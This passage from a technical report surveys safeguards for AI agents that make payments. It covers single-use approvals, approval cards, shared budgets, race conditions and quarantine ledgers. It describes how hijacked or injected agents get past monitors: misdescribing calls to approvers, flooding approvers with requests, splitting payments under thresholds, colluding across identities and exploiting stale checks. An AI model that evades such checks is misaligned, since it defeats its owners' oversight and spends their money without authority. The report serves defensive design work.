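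Li also added an idempotency key to every service that needed one. The agents used the keys without special prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or made up a new one for the retry. This is a good reason to compute the key from the approval record, as CapLease does, rather than leaving it to the model.

Xu and colleagues then compared several safeguards on 282 matched workflows. Progent enforces a programmable policy about which calls an agent may make. PACT, the monitor by Fan and colleagues, tracks the source of each argument. SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each kind of failure got through.

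| Safeguard | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PACT | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server ledger with an authority check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of 100 reflect what Progent and PACT were designed to do, which is judge whether an action is allowed and not how many times, rather than poor design. CapLease has the opposite limitation. It only counts uses of actions approved elsewhere, so without a separate authority check it let through every unauthorized first action in this test.

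The server ledger in the last row prevented every failure that CapLease prevented, including those in tests with simultaneous requests, crashes and delegated work. Both keep the same record and go through the same states, but CapLease gives the executor a signed document containing the whole record, while the ledger gives it only a reference. The protection therefore comes from the record and its states. A signed document is useful when separate components need to read the terms of an approval. For a small firm with one monitor, an ordinary database table would protect just as well.

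Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the program at twelve different points, in 12,000 trials. No duplicate payments occurred when the receiver honoured the keys, but duplicates appeared with a receiver that ignored them. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues set out seven properties that an approval needs before it can protect a user from a hijacked agent, and checked ten agent runtimes for six of them. A runtime is the software that runs an agent's loop and pauses it when a call needs approval. They tested nine runtimes using a stand-in for the model, and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have two approval mechanisms and one has none, so the counts below cover only the mechanisms they could measure.

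| Property | Meaning | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing that the agent controls can produce or reuse an approval | Not measured, because most approvals run inside the agent's own process and fail by design |
| Binding | The action that runs is exactly the one approved | 3 of 8 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Single use | An approval expires and works once | 2 of 7 passed, 5 passed in part |
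| Trusted display | Trusted code, not the agent, writes what the approver reads | Judged from the code; most runtimes leave this to the developer |
| Proof for others | A third party can verify who approved what | None, judged from the code |
| Limited scope | A standing permission covers only what the approver accepted | Not audited |
| Resistance to floods | An agent can't win approval by asking again and again | 0 of 7 passed |

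The mechanisms in the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit passed the binding test. In the four that failed, the arguments could change between the approval and the call.

The five partial results for single use arise because each runtime marks an approval as used in the saved state of the run. If a developer restores an earlier saved state, perhaps to recover from a crash, the approval is unused again. The two mechanisms that passed avoid this by asking for approval on every call. To remember approvals and still enforce single use, a runtime has to store them outside the state that it restores.

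The audit covers the runtimes' default behavior. Developers can close several of these gaps by keeping their own records and by accepting a resumed run only from a program they trust. Keeping approval independent of the agent takes more work. Biometric Update's article points out that a record of confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. It recommends requiring something the agent can't produce for risky requests, such as a tap on a passkey (a cryptographic key stored on the user's device).

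### Drawing the card from the real call

Even an approval for one exact call can mislead the owner if the agent writes the request, because the owner is then approving the agent's description, which may leave out whatever matters most. ASU builds its approval card from the stored call. The card lists every recipient and argument, and shows any explanation from the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted.

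Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers, since some deployed agents already send approval requests to a model. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. In one case, a user had asked the agent to email a report to the boss, but the call included a second recipient that the agent's description didn't mention. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

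The models caught 30% of all the harmful requests with the agent's description and 98% with the card, and every model improved. The card also made them refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the description alone. In 88 of those 103 refusals, the models objected to the placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

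These approvers were language models, and the study collected no data on people. Kodathala and colleagues did simulate human approvers with simple programs, and the results depended on what information the programs used. In 609 attack cases built from AgentDojo, with an agent that lied about its action, a program that compared the request with the task let 54% of attacks through when it read the agent's description and 3% when it read the card. A program that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible still let 54% through with the card, but only 5% once the explanation was removed. The language models hardly changed their decisions when the explanation was removed. It is unclear from these results which approver a busy office owner would resemble, so leaving the agent's explanation off the card seems safer.

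*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. The card shows the destination, recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't alter it. Just before submitting, the browser checks that the action still matches the card. In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user here too, so the result shows that the card contained the facts needed to refuse, but not that people would notice them.

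No card solves the problem of too many requests. Even with limits on how often an agent could ask, floods of requests got an approval from a simulated, imperfect human between 45% and 60% of the time, and without limits they always did. A firm can reduce requests by asking only about large payments, but then the small ones never reach an approver. In the same tests, splitting a large payment into pieces below the approval threshold worked every time under every design, but never after Kodathala and colleagues limited the total paid within ten minutes.

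## Delegated budgets: dividing a limit among several agents

The office's $500 budget covers payments by both the assistant and the sub-agents, so the monitor has to enforce one limit across all of them.

### Cap, ceiling and balance

Developers use the word "budget" for three different things. A cap limits each call, for example to $200 per payment. A ceiling is an amount written into the token that an agent carries, such as "up to $500". A balance is a stored number that falls with every payment. Only the balance stops the office's three sub-agents from paying $180 each:

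| Limit | Comparison for each payment | Result | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $200 per payment | $180 against $200 every time | allow all three | $540 |
| Ceiling of $500 in each sub-agent's token | $180 against $500 every time | allow all three | $540 |
| One shared balance of $500 | $180 against $500, then $320, then $140 | allow two, refuse one | $360 |

A program could track each sub-agent's spending separately and compare it with that sub-agent's ceiling, but the three sub-agents could still spend $1,500 between them.

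Many systems don't keep a running total of what agents spend. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) describes agent tokens that carry a dollar ceiling and warns that the ceiling is not a running balance. A server that receives a token checks that the declared budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The agent can record its actual cost afterwards for auditors, but Prakash leaves enforcing a total to the program that runs the agents.

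### Narrowing a permission does not divide it

Delegation systems usually enforce attenuation, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. With OAuth token exchange, an agent presents its token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the sub-agent, possibly with fewer scopes. Only the server can narrow the token, so the agent has to contact it at every handover.

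Ordinary scopes also don't include amounts. A bank can ask a user to let an agent make transfers, but not to let it transfer $100 to Bob (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026). An extension called rich authorization requests can add the amount and the recipient, but Sharma and colleagues object that the user would then have to authorize every call separately. An advance permission can't state an amount that depends on a later lookup, such as a quarter of the user's bank balance.

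Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The holder adds a condition, such as "at most $180", and computes a new signature from the old signature and the condition. The holder passes on the new signature but not the old one, so the recipient can't remove the condition. Prakash points out that any server that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key behind it and could use that key to forge others.

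AIP uses public-key signatures, so a server can verify a token without being able to forge one. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block to the token. In Prakash's example, a company gives a coordinating agent every tool and $5.00. The coordinator gives a research agent two tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a helper one tool and $0.10. A block that adds a tool or raises the amount makes the token invalid, and in Prakash's tests all 100 attempts to widen a token failed. Muruaga's monitor applies the same rule to its ceilings, which cannot rise along the chain from the user to the sub-agent.

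These tests don't show that the tokens conserve money. The coordinator could give eleven research agents $0.50 each, and every token would be valid because $0.50 is less than $5.00. Together they would permit $5.50. If *b* is the parent's budget and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are its children's, attenuation requires only that

*b*ᵢ ≤ *b* for each child *i*

whereas a limit on the total requires that

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b*

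In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain how permissions differ from budgets. Two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission even though only one of them may spend the last dollar. Ten sub-agents can share permission to search the supplier directory without taking anything from one another, but if two of them each get the right to spend the same $180, the firm may spend $360.

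### The conservation law

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) presents the requirement as a conservation law. A contract specifies an agent's task, tools, resource limits, deadline and conditions for success, and the agent can write smaller contracts for sub-agents. The sub-agents' budgets may not add up to more than the parent's, and all the agents together may not consume more than the system's budget.

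To enforce this during a run, the monitor has to compare new allocations with what the parent has left, not with its original budget. If the assistant paid $100 itself and then handed out $500, the allocations would match its original budget, but total spending could reach $600. The parent must also give up what it hands over. The monitor therefore needs two operations:

- **Handing over.** A parent with balance *r* can hand over an amount *a* only if 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *r*. Its balance falls to *r* − *a*, and the child's balance rises by *a*.
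- **Returning.** A child can return any amount up to its own balance. Its balance falls by that amount, and the parent's rises by the same amount.

The balances and the total paid always add up to $500, because neither operation changes that sum. A payment lowers one balance and raises the total paid by the same amount.

Suppose sub-agents A, B and C must each pay a $180 bill. The assistant gives $180 each to A and B, gives C $120, and keeps $20. B then finds that its supplier has given it a $60 credit, so it pays only $120.

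| Event | Assistant | A | B | C | Paid so far | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Assistant divides the budget | $20 | $180 | $180 | $120 | $0 | $500 |
| A pays $180 | $20 | $0 | $180 | $120 | $180 | $500 |
| B pays $120 | $20 | $0 | $60 | $120 | $300 | $500 |
| B returns $60 | $80 | $0 | $0 | $120 | $300 | $500 |
| Assistant gives C $60 more | $20 | $0 | $0 | $180 | $300 | $500 |
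| C pays $180 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $480 | $500 |

Without the credit, B would have had nothing to return, and the monitor would have refused C's payment. If C divided its $180 among its own helpers, the sum would still be $500, and the same arithmetic works at any depth of delegation. B can safely return the $60 only if no unfinished payment might still use it, which is hard to know when a bank's reply gets lost.

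The requirement that *a* be at least zero is easy to forget. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for agents that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $20 could hand over −$100 and end up with $120. The developers have fixed this. The library also refuses to create a child with no limit on a resource if the parent has a limit on it.

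A budget can also cover several resources, such as dollars, paid calls and messages. Zhu and Wang apply the law to each one separately, so an agent can't use spare dollars to send more messages unless somebody has authorized an exchange rate. They also consider an agent that combines the work of several others. It can't add up the balances those agents report, because A and B might both be reporting the assistant's remaining $20. It can combine only balances that have no money in common, and combining them uses up the originals.

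### Dividing in advance or sharing one balance

The assistant can divide the $500 before the sub-agents start, or the monitor can keep one central balance that they all draw on. Ye and Tan describe several ways to divide a budget in advance. The parent agent can give equal shares, weight the shares by how hard each task seems, or let the agents request amounts and limit what each can get. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs.

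Dividing a budget in advance can leave money unused while agents still need it. With a 10% reserve and equal shares, each of the three sub-agents gets $150, so none can pay its $180 bill, even though the budget could cover two of the bills. Ye and Tan's method returns unused money to a shared pool as agents finish, but this doesn't help if every agent is waiting for more.

A central balance leaves no money stranded in this example, since the monitor allows the first two payments and refuses the third. But every sub-agent has to reach the central record before it pays, so one that loses its connection must stop paying. Separate allocations also keep one malfunctioning sub-agent from using up the whole budget, which a central balance alone does not.

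Zhu and Wang prove that agents who are cut off from one another can safely keep spending only from money set aside for each of them. Suppose $180 is left, and A and B lose contact with each other and with the central record. A cannot tell whether B has paid, so a rule that lets either of them spend the $180 would let both do so. Somebody must therefore assign the money to one of them before the connection fails.

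Ye and Tan tested dividing a budget in advance among three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The limit was 100,000 tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. The allocations stayed within the total in all 50 runs, but one agent that was allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

The overshoot was possible because a provider reports the number of tokens only after a call finishes. Ye and Tan's monitor could therefore stop the next call but not the one that broke the limit. Their report of zero violations means only that the agents' allocations never added up to more than the total limit; individual agents could still exceed their allocations. The problem is smaller for invoices, because the call includes the amount and the monitor can check it before any money moves.

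### What causes budget overruns

In late 2025, according to an account that Ye and Tan cite, two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. These bills are for running the agents, not for purchases they made. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges, and a Claude Code user reported $235 in four days.

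Khan also collected 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature, and sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agents retried in a loop | 27 |
| The software didn't show or count costs properly | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied costs | 13 |
| The software had no overall budget feature | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spent at once | 11 |
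| The software dropped settings meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflated costs | 6 |

Only 11 entries involve spending by several sub-agents, so most of these overruns would need a limit even with a single agent. The counts are rough, since two people who classified the entries independently agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Khan also searched specifically for cost problems in projects that had discussed them, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in many systems but not how often they happen.

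### A budget that a program can move but not copy

Khan's remedy for careless delegation uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. After a program passes a value of a suitable type to a function, any later use of the original variable is a compile error. Khan defines a `Budget` type that holds an amount. A program can create a budget, spend from it, split it into two, or merge two into one. Spending uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one. Splitting uses up the parent and returns two children that add up to it.

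A program may use a value of type `Budget` once or not at all, which is a looser rule than the linear logic that Garg and colleagues used for one-time permissions. Losing a budget is safe because the program then spends less than it could have.

To test the type, Khan ran three sub-agents at the same time under a shared limit of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each model call cost 23 units, so three calls would cost 69.

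| Program | Limit | Calls allowed | Spent | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, checks first and subtracts later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locks the balance and reserves 31 units per call | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, splits the budget into three | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, splits the budget into three | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The careless Python program overspent because all three sub-agents checked the balance before any of them subtracted a cost. Khan tried three ways of making the same mistake in Rust, and the compiler rejected each one. The careful Python program also stayed within the limit, so the Rust type's advantage is that a programmer can't forget to handle the shared balance correctly, not that it enforces a stricter limit than a correct counter would.

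Dividing a budget in advance can block calls that the undivided budget would cover. In the Rust program with a limit of 60 units, each sub-agent received 20 units but had to reserve 31 before making a call, so the program refused all three calls. The Python program kept one balance and had enough for one call.

Khan lists several limits on this protection. The compiler checks a single program, so it can't stop two copies of the program on different machines from each starting with the full budget. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, and most of the incidents involved Python. Code that is allowed to create budgets could create too many, so Khan restricts which parts of a program may create them.

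The spending limit depends on estimating a call's cost in advance. The default estimator reserved about six times the actual cost on average. In one test with a $0.05 limit, the program refused 18 of 40 calls after spending $0.0404, because the remaining money couldn't cover the next estimate. The estimate can be too low for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover.

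### Valid payments that break the intended limit

Agents have also begun to pay one another for services. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make these payments over blockchains and describes three ways to restrict spending. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, can limit the functions an agent may call. A token allowance sets the amount a particular spender may transfer. Programmable wallets can check how often an agent pays and how much it has spent in total.

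In their survey, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a series of valid payments can break the limit the owner intended, through repetition, fragmentation or timing. An agent might make the same allowed payment ten times, or split a $540 purchase into three payments of $180 to stay under the office's $200 threshold. They apply this warning to all three kinds of restriction, which seems too broad. A wallet that tracks total spending catches repetition and fragmentation, because ten payments of $50 reduce the balance by as much as one payment of $500.

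If the budget is $500 per calendar day, an agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. A limit on spending in the last 24 hours, like the one in Peng and Wu's example, prevents this. To apply it exactly, the monitor must store the time and amount of each recent payment, rather than a single total, so that it can stop counting each one after 24 hours.

The balance also has to belong to the owner's budget, not to an individual agent. If each sub-agent has its own $500 allowance, the assistant can raise the total by starting more sub-agents. The survey describes a similar problem with colluding agents, who spread payments across several identities while keeping each identity within its own limit. The monitor can charge all payments by one owner's agents to one balance, but it can't do this for colluding agents unless it can find out that they are connected.

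Even a correct budget balance can't show that a payment is the one the user wanted. Sharma and colleagues point out that a limit of $500 per transaction doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In their system, PAuth, each server uses a language model to infer the expected calls and their amounts from the user's request. If the request is to pay a quarter of a bank balance and the bank reports $400, the server accepts a payment of $100 and refuses $101. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls.

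That result depends on the model translating the request correctly and the user stating it unambiguously. PAuth also authorizes each task separately. If the office's owner requested three payments of $180 in three tasks, every payment would match its request, but the firm would still need a shared balance to stay within $500.

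## Concurrent agents, lost replies and late payments

A monitor can keep accurate records and still allow a violation if the facts change between its check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Agents are prone to it because they run several calls at once, wait for people to answer, and use outside services whose replies sometimes get lost.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of 66 agent tasks on which 12% of runs contained a race between a check and the action that relied on it. Rewriting the prompts, watching for changed data and merging the check and the action into one tool reduced the share only to 8%. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that coding agents run parallel calls and sub-agents that write to shared files without locks, so one agent can overwrite another's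 work. Of the agents it examined, only Claude Code has a file-writing tool that checks whether the file has changed since the agent read it.

### Two correct checks and one overspent budget

Peng and Wu give a minimal example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two of its agents each propose a transfer of 1 credit at the same moment. The monitor checks each transfer against the recorded total of 9 and allows it because the new total would be 10. Both transfers go through, bringing the team's spending to 11 credits.

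Peng and Wu call this failure stale authorization, which means acting on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. Each check was correct when the monitor made it. The transfers come from different accounts and conflict only through the team's total, which the monitor read twice before either transfer changed it. A database that only prevents two programs from changing the same account would therefore let both proceed.

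Human approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and the monitor asks a manager to approve agent A's one-credit transfer. Agent B spends the last credit before the manager approves the transfer. If the monitor treats that approval as final, the team spends 11 credits. If it checks the budget again, it refuses the approved transfer, and somebody has to sort out the purchase by hand.

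### What counts as correct

Peng and Wu define correct behaviour as policy-state serializability. In plain words, the state of the records just before each action took effect must have permitted that action. More exactly, it must be possible to put the finished actions in a single order that explains every decision. If *S*ᵢ is the record just before action *i*, *P* is the policy and *E* is the change that an action makes to the record, then

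*d*ᵢ = *P*(requestᵢ, *S*ᵢ)

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*(*S*ᵢ, requestᵢ) if *d*ᵢ is allow, and *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ if *d*ᵢ is deny

The order must also produce the same final record as the real run, and if one action finished before another began, it must come first.

In either order, the total is already 10 when the policy checks the later transfer, so the policy refuses it. A run in which both transfers go through therefore matches neither order. The definition doesn't specify which agent should get the last credit, and it allows actions to overlap if they don't affect each other's decisions. It also covers only finished actions. A transfer waiting for a manager's approval has no place in the order yet, so a system can satisfy the definition and still refuse every approved transfer whose money has since been spent elsewhere.

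### Keeping the check and the payment together

The simplest solution is a global lock, with the monitor handling one action at a time, from the check to the payment. This gives correct results, but one team's slow payment delays every other team. If an action needs a manager's approval, either everyone waits for the manager or the monitor releases the lock and checks again later.

A developer can instead put the check and the payment in one database transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all. Then only payments that share a budget have to wait for one another. But the rule becomes part of the trusted payment code, so changing a limit requires changing and reviewing that code.

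MasuGate, Peng and Wu's system, keeps the rules in separate short policies. The developer of each tool declares which shared records it reads or changes. In the example, both the budget total and the transfer tool name the scope `team-budget:research`. For each request, MasuGate does the following:

1. List the scopes that the policy reads and that the action reads or changes.
2. Lock those scopes.
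3. Evaluate the policy on the current values.
4. If the policy allows the action, carry it out and update the records before releasing the locks.

Actions that share no scope can run at the same time. When a transfer needs approval, MasuGate can also reserve the amount so that no other agent can spend it while the manager decides.

The guarantee depends on developers declaring every necessary scope, because a missing one leaves a record unprotected. An unnecessary scope only slows the system down. The guarantee also fails if a program changes the budget without going through MasuGate.

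### MasuGate's results

Peng and Wu sent 256 transfers against a budget that could cover 50. A program that checked the budget first and paid afterwards allowed about 79. Cedar, which received the total from the calling program, allowed about 81. The global lock, the hand-written transaction and MasuGate each allowed exactly 50.

They then measured speed with 512 transfers over 16 scopes, all within budget. The table gives transfers per second:

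| Added time per transfer | Global lock | Hand-written transaction | MasuGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 102 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| 10 milliseconds | 52.7 | about 93 | 86.4 |

The hand-written transaction was as safe as MasuGate and at least as fast in practice, so the argument for MasuGate is easier maintenance. Peng and Wu made five changes to the rules, such as adding a limit per agent and extending the budget window from a day to a week. These required changing 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy with MasuGate. The sample is small and the researchers chose the changes themselves, but it is plausible that MasuGate reduces changes to trusted code.

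In another test, one transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived.

| Method | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock, held until the answer | 0 of 16 | paid |
| Global lock, released and checked again | 16 of 16 | refused |
| MasuGate, checked again | 16 of 16 | refused |
| MasuGate, scope held until the answer | 16 of 16 | paid |
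| MasuGate, amount reserved | 16 of 16 | paid |

Checking again keeps the budget safe but loses the approval, because the competitor has spent the money. Holding the scope makes the competitor wait about a second for the manager's answer before MasuGate refuses it. With a reservation, MasuGate refuses the competitor at once. When the prototype ran with 64 teams and many approvals outstanding, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait, even with reservations.

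The last experiment ran 256 scripted purchasing workflows, without a language model, under a daily cost limit, team budgets and stock limits. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two existing toolkits that apply policies to agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. On average, Microsoft's toolkit completed 71.6 purchases, including 12.6 based on outdated decisions. Omnigent completed 107.6, including 41.4 based on outdated decisions. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid.

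Microsoft's toolkit never broke the daily cost limit, because its cost counter checks the limit and adds the charge in one step. Its decisions about team budgets and stock lacked this protection, and it broke those limits in every run. A monitor can update one record safely and still base a decision on an outdated value from another.

### The refund that allowed a third payment

MasuGate can lock the budget and make the transfer in one step because its test database held both. A bank keeps its own records, and most outside services can't take part in the firm's database transactions. Peng and Wu leave that case to future work.

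Zhu and Wang show how a lost reply can lead agents to exceed a shared budget. A coordinator has a budget for two payments and gives one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. After a while the controller, the program that manages the agents, marks A as failed and returns A's share to the budget. B uses it to make a second payment. Then A's original payment, which was only delayed, goes through, bringing the total to three.

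The allocations never added up to more than two, so the conservation law held. The controller's books even balance, because they show only B's two payments. An idempotency key wouldn't have prevented the error, since B's extra payment is a different payment with its own key.

Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve the problem. When the time runs out, the controller still can't tell whether the bank is processing the request or never received it, and a refund is correct only if the bank never received it. Looking up the account has the same weakness while a request is on its way, which is why Li's agents so often paid twice then. Asking the supplier to return the money later can fail or cost money.

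### Six places for the money

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money charged until somebody can prove what happened:

1. The agent's durable store reserves the most that the payment could cost and records the exact payment, its recipient and its idempotency key.
2. Just before sending, the store moves the amount into quarantine, which means that the money may already have gone.
3. A gateway, the only program with access to the bank, verifies a signed permit and sends the payment.
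4. If the gateway returns an authenticated receipt, the store marks the actual cost as committed and makes any remainder available again.
5. If the gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and never can, the store makes the whole amount available.
6. Without either proof, the amount stays in quarantine. An administrator may eventually write it off as forfeited.

To prove that a payment can never happen, the gateway needs a fence. The gateway raises a generation number and then refuses any new request that carries an older one. The fence can't stop a request that the gateway has already accepted, so the gateway must also confirm that it never accepted the request for this payment.

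At every moment, including during a crash, the following equation must hold:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit when one agent has handed it over and the other hasn't yet accepted it. Neither agent may spend money in transit. The table applies the equation to the two agents, with amounts counted in payments. No money is in transit or forfeited in this example.

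| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each hold one payment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A reserves its payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A's store prepares to send it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The reply gets lost and time runs out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The bank confirms A's payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

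The refund error would have moved the amount of one payment from quarantined to available at the timeout, and B could have spent it. Because the money is still in quarantine, B has nothing to spend.

Reserved and quarantined money need separate entries because the program must treat them differently after a crash. As with one-time approvals, the store records the change first, moving the amount from reserved to quarantine before the program sends the payment. If the program crashes while the amount is still reserved, it can't have sent the payment, so it can safely take the money back. If it crashes after the move, the payment may have been sent, so it can't safely do that. A crash can therefore tie up money, but every payment sent is still covered.

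The equation protects only the ledger, which still balanced in the refund error. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real payment to match exactly one ledger entry that holds at least the amount paid. This requires the gateway to recognise repeated requests, enforce the fence and answer queries about past payments, and no agent may hold credentials that bypass it. If a service issues receipts but can't answer queries, money held for payments with unknown outcomes may stay frozen permanently. If the only record of a payment is the agent's own report, the ledger is little evidence of actual spending. A hijacked agent can also tie up its own share of the budget by starting payments that never resolve, but it can't touch other agents' shares.

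Zhu and Wang tested the payment steps with ten crash and delay scenarios, killing processes nine times at chosen points. A separate checker found no violation, though it did detect the error in a version they had deliberately weakened to refund money after a timeout. They also checked all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two agents and two units of money, and found no violation. The experiments used simulated services and no language model, and the crash tests didn't cover transfers of money between separate stores.

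### An agent that loses contact

The agents themselves can face the same lack of information when they lose contact with one another, so an agent that is cut off can safely spend only money set aside for it alone.

In Zhu and Wang's proof, a system promises agents A and B that either can make the last payment alone. If only one of them receives a request to pay, that agent must approve it. When both receive requests, each has the same information as if it were the only one with a request, so both approve. Letting each agent decide by tossing a coin doesn't help, because if each might approve when only it has a request, both might approve when both have one.

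An agent that has used up its own share must therefore refuse further payments until the connection returns, even if another agent has money left.

### When a use counts as spent

Systems differ on when they count a payment or an approval as used. Dogwood, an AWS policy language whose rules can refer to earlier calls, lets the rule writer choose. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that the gateway records a request event when it allows a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when it refuses the call or the tool fails.

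InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have come back yet, so the agent spends $6,000. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then blocks the third transfer.

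AWS's sample budget adds up requests, but its sample one-time approval depends on responses, allowing a transfer if none has completed since the latest approval. AWS chose completions because the gateway includes the current request in the history, so a rule that checked for requests would block the transfer under review. But if two transfers arrive together after one approval, neither has completed and the rule allows both. If a transfer succeeds but its reply is lost, the approval may also look unused. The approval systems described earlier avoid both problems by subtracting the use before the call.

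| When the monitor counts a payment | Payments that arrive together | Reply gets lost | Payment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | monitor counts them all | payment stays counted | payment stays counted although no money moved |
| On success | monitor may allow too many | a real payment may go uncounted | nothing counted |
| Before the call, then settled on proof | monitor counts them all | amount stays charged until there is proof | amount returns once there is proof |

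When a system can't get proof of a payment's outcome, the safe choice is to count the payment before the call, but failed payments then use up the budget. A rolling window eventually releases that money. AWS's sample budget covers five minutes, so a failed transfer stops counting after that, but so does one that may still go through.

### Checking again at the moment of action

After a check, an administrator may withdraw an agent's authority or replace the policy, just as the available money may change. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes BSC-R, a system that covers such changes. When BSC-R permits an action, it issues a single-use token tied to the exact action and to the facts that justified it, including the agent's authority, the policy version and the taint. The program that carries out the action compares those facts with the current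 ones and uses up the token in the same step as the action.

Shu tested this on 10,302 proposed calls, using a separate program to change some of the facts after permission but before the action, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid. BSC-R stopped all of these and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Checking only that the action hadn't changed let through 60.5% of the invalid calls, and checking only the agent's authority and related facts let through 39.0%. An early check alone necessarily let all of them through, because every change came after it.

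The test changed facts that the token recorded. On a suite of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, BSC-R let through 25%. Many of those attacks broke rules about facts outside the token, such as where data had come from or which route it had taken, and checking again doesn't help with facts that the token leaves out.

### The same race with taint

A session label can also be out of date when the monitor checks a call. Suppose the office assistant reads a stranger's mail, and the program shows the model the text before raising the label. The model can then propose sending out the financial report while the record still shows no outside mail, and the monitor allows the call even though the stranger's text prompted it. The program must therefore record the new label before the model sees the result.

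AWS's *Temporal policies* tells developers to wait for a call's response before making another call that depends on it, and the companion manual adds that the gateway records the response shortly after the call completes. This is reasonable for a well-behaved agent, but a planted instruction could tell the agent to send the report without waiting. A safer rule would block sending as soon as the gateway has allowed the request to read outside mail. It would sometimes block the agent unnecessarily, for instance when the inbox is empty, just as a budget that counts requests also counts failed payments.

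Not every overlap is dangerous. If the model proposes reading the mail and sending the report in the same step, the monitor may check both calls against a clean label. But the stranger can't have influenced the second call, because the model wrote it before reading the mail. To judge a stranger's influence on a call, the monitor needs the label from when the model wrote it, whereas a budget check needs the total from when the money moves.

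Data that a tool fetches later can change after the monitor has checked it. Suppose a mail tool attaches a file by name, and the monitor checks the file while it contains only public prices. If another agent adds salary figures before the tool reads the file, the email will include them. The monitor can prevent this by making one copy of the file, checking that copy and sending it.

Giving each agent its own label removes some of these races. Kravchenko and colleagues do this in APPA with disposable branches, which are copies of an agent. The original agent's label changes only when a copy returns a value, and the original takes on the value and its label in the same step. If the original abandons the copy, the original's label doesn't change.

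## Keeping the record through summaries, memory and sub-agents

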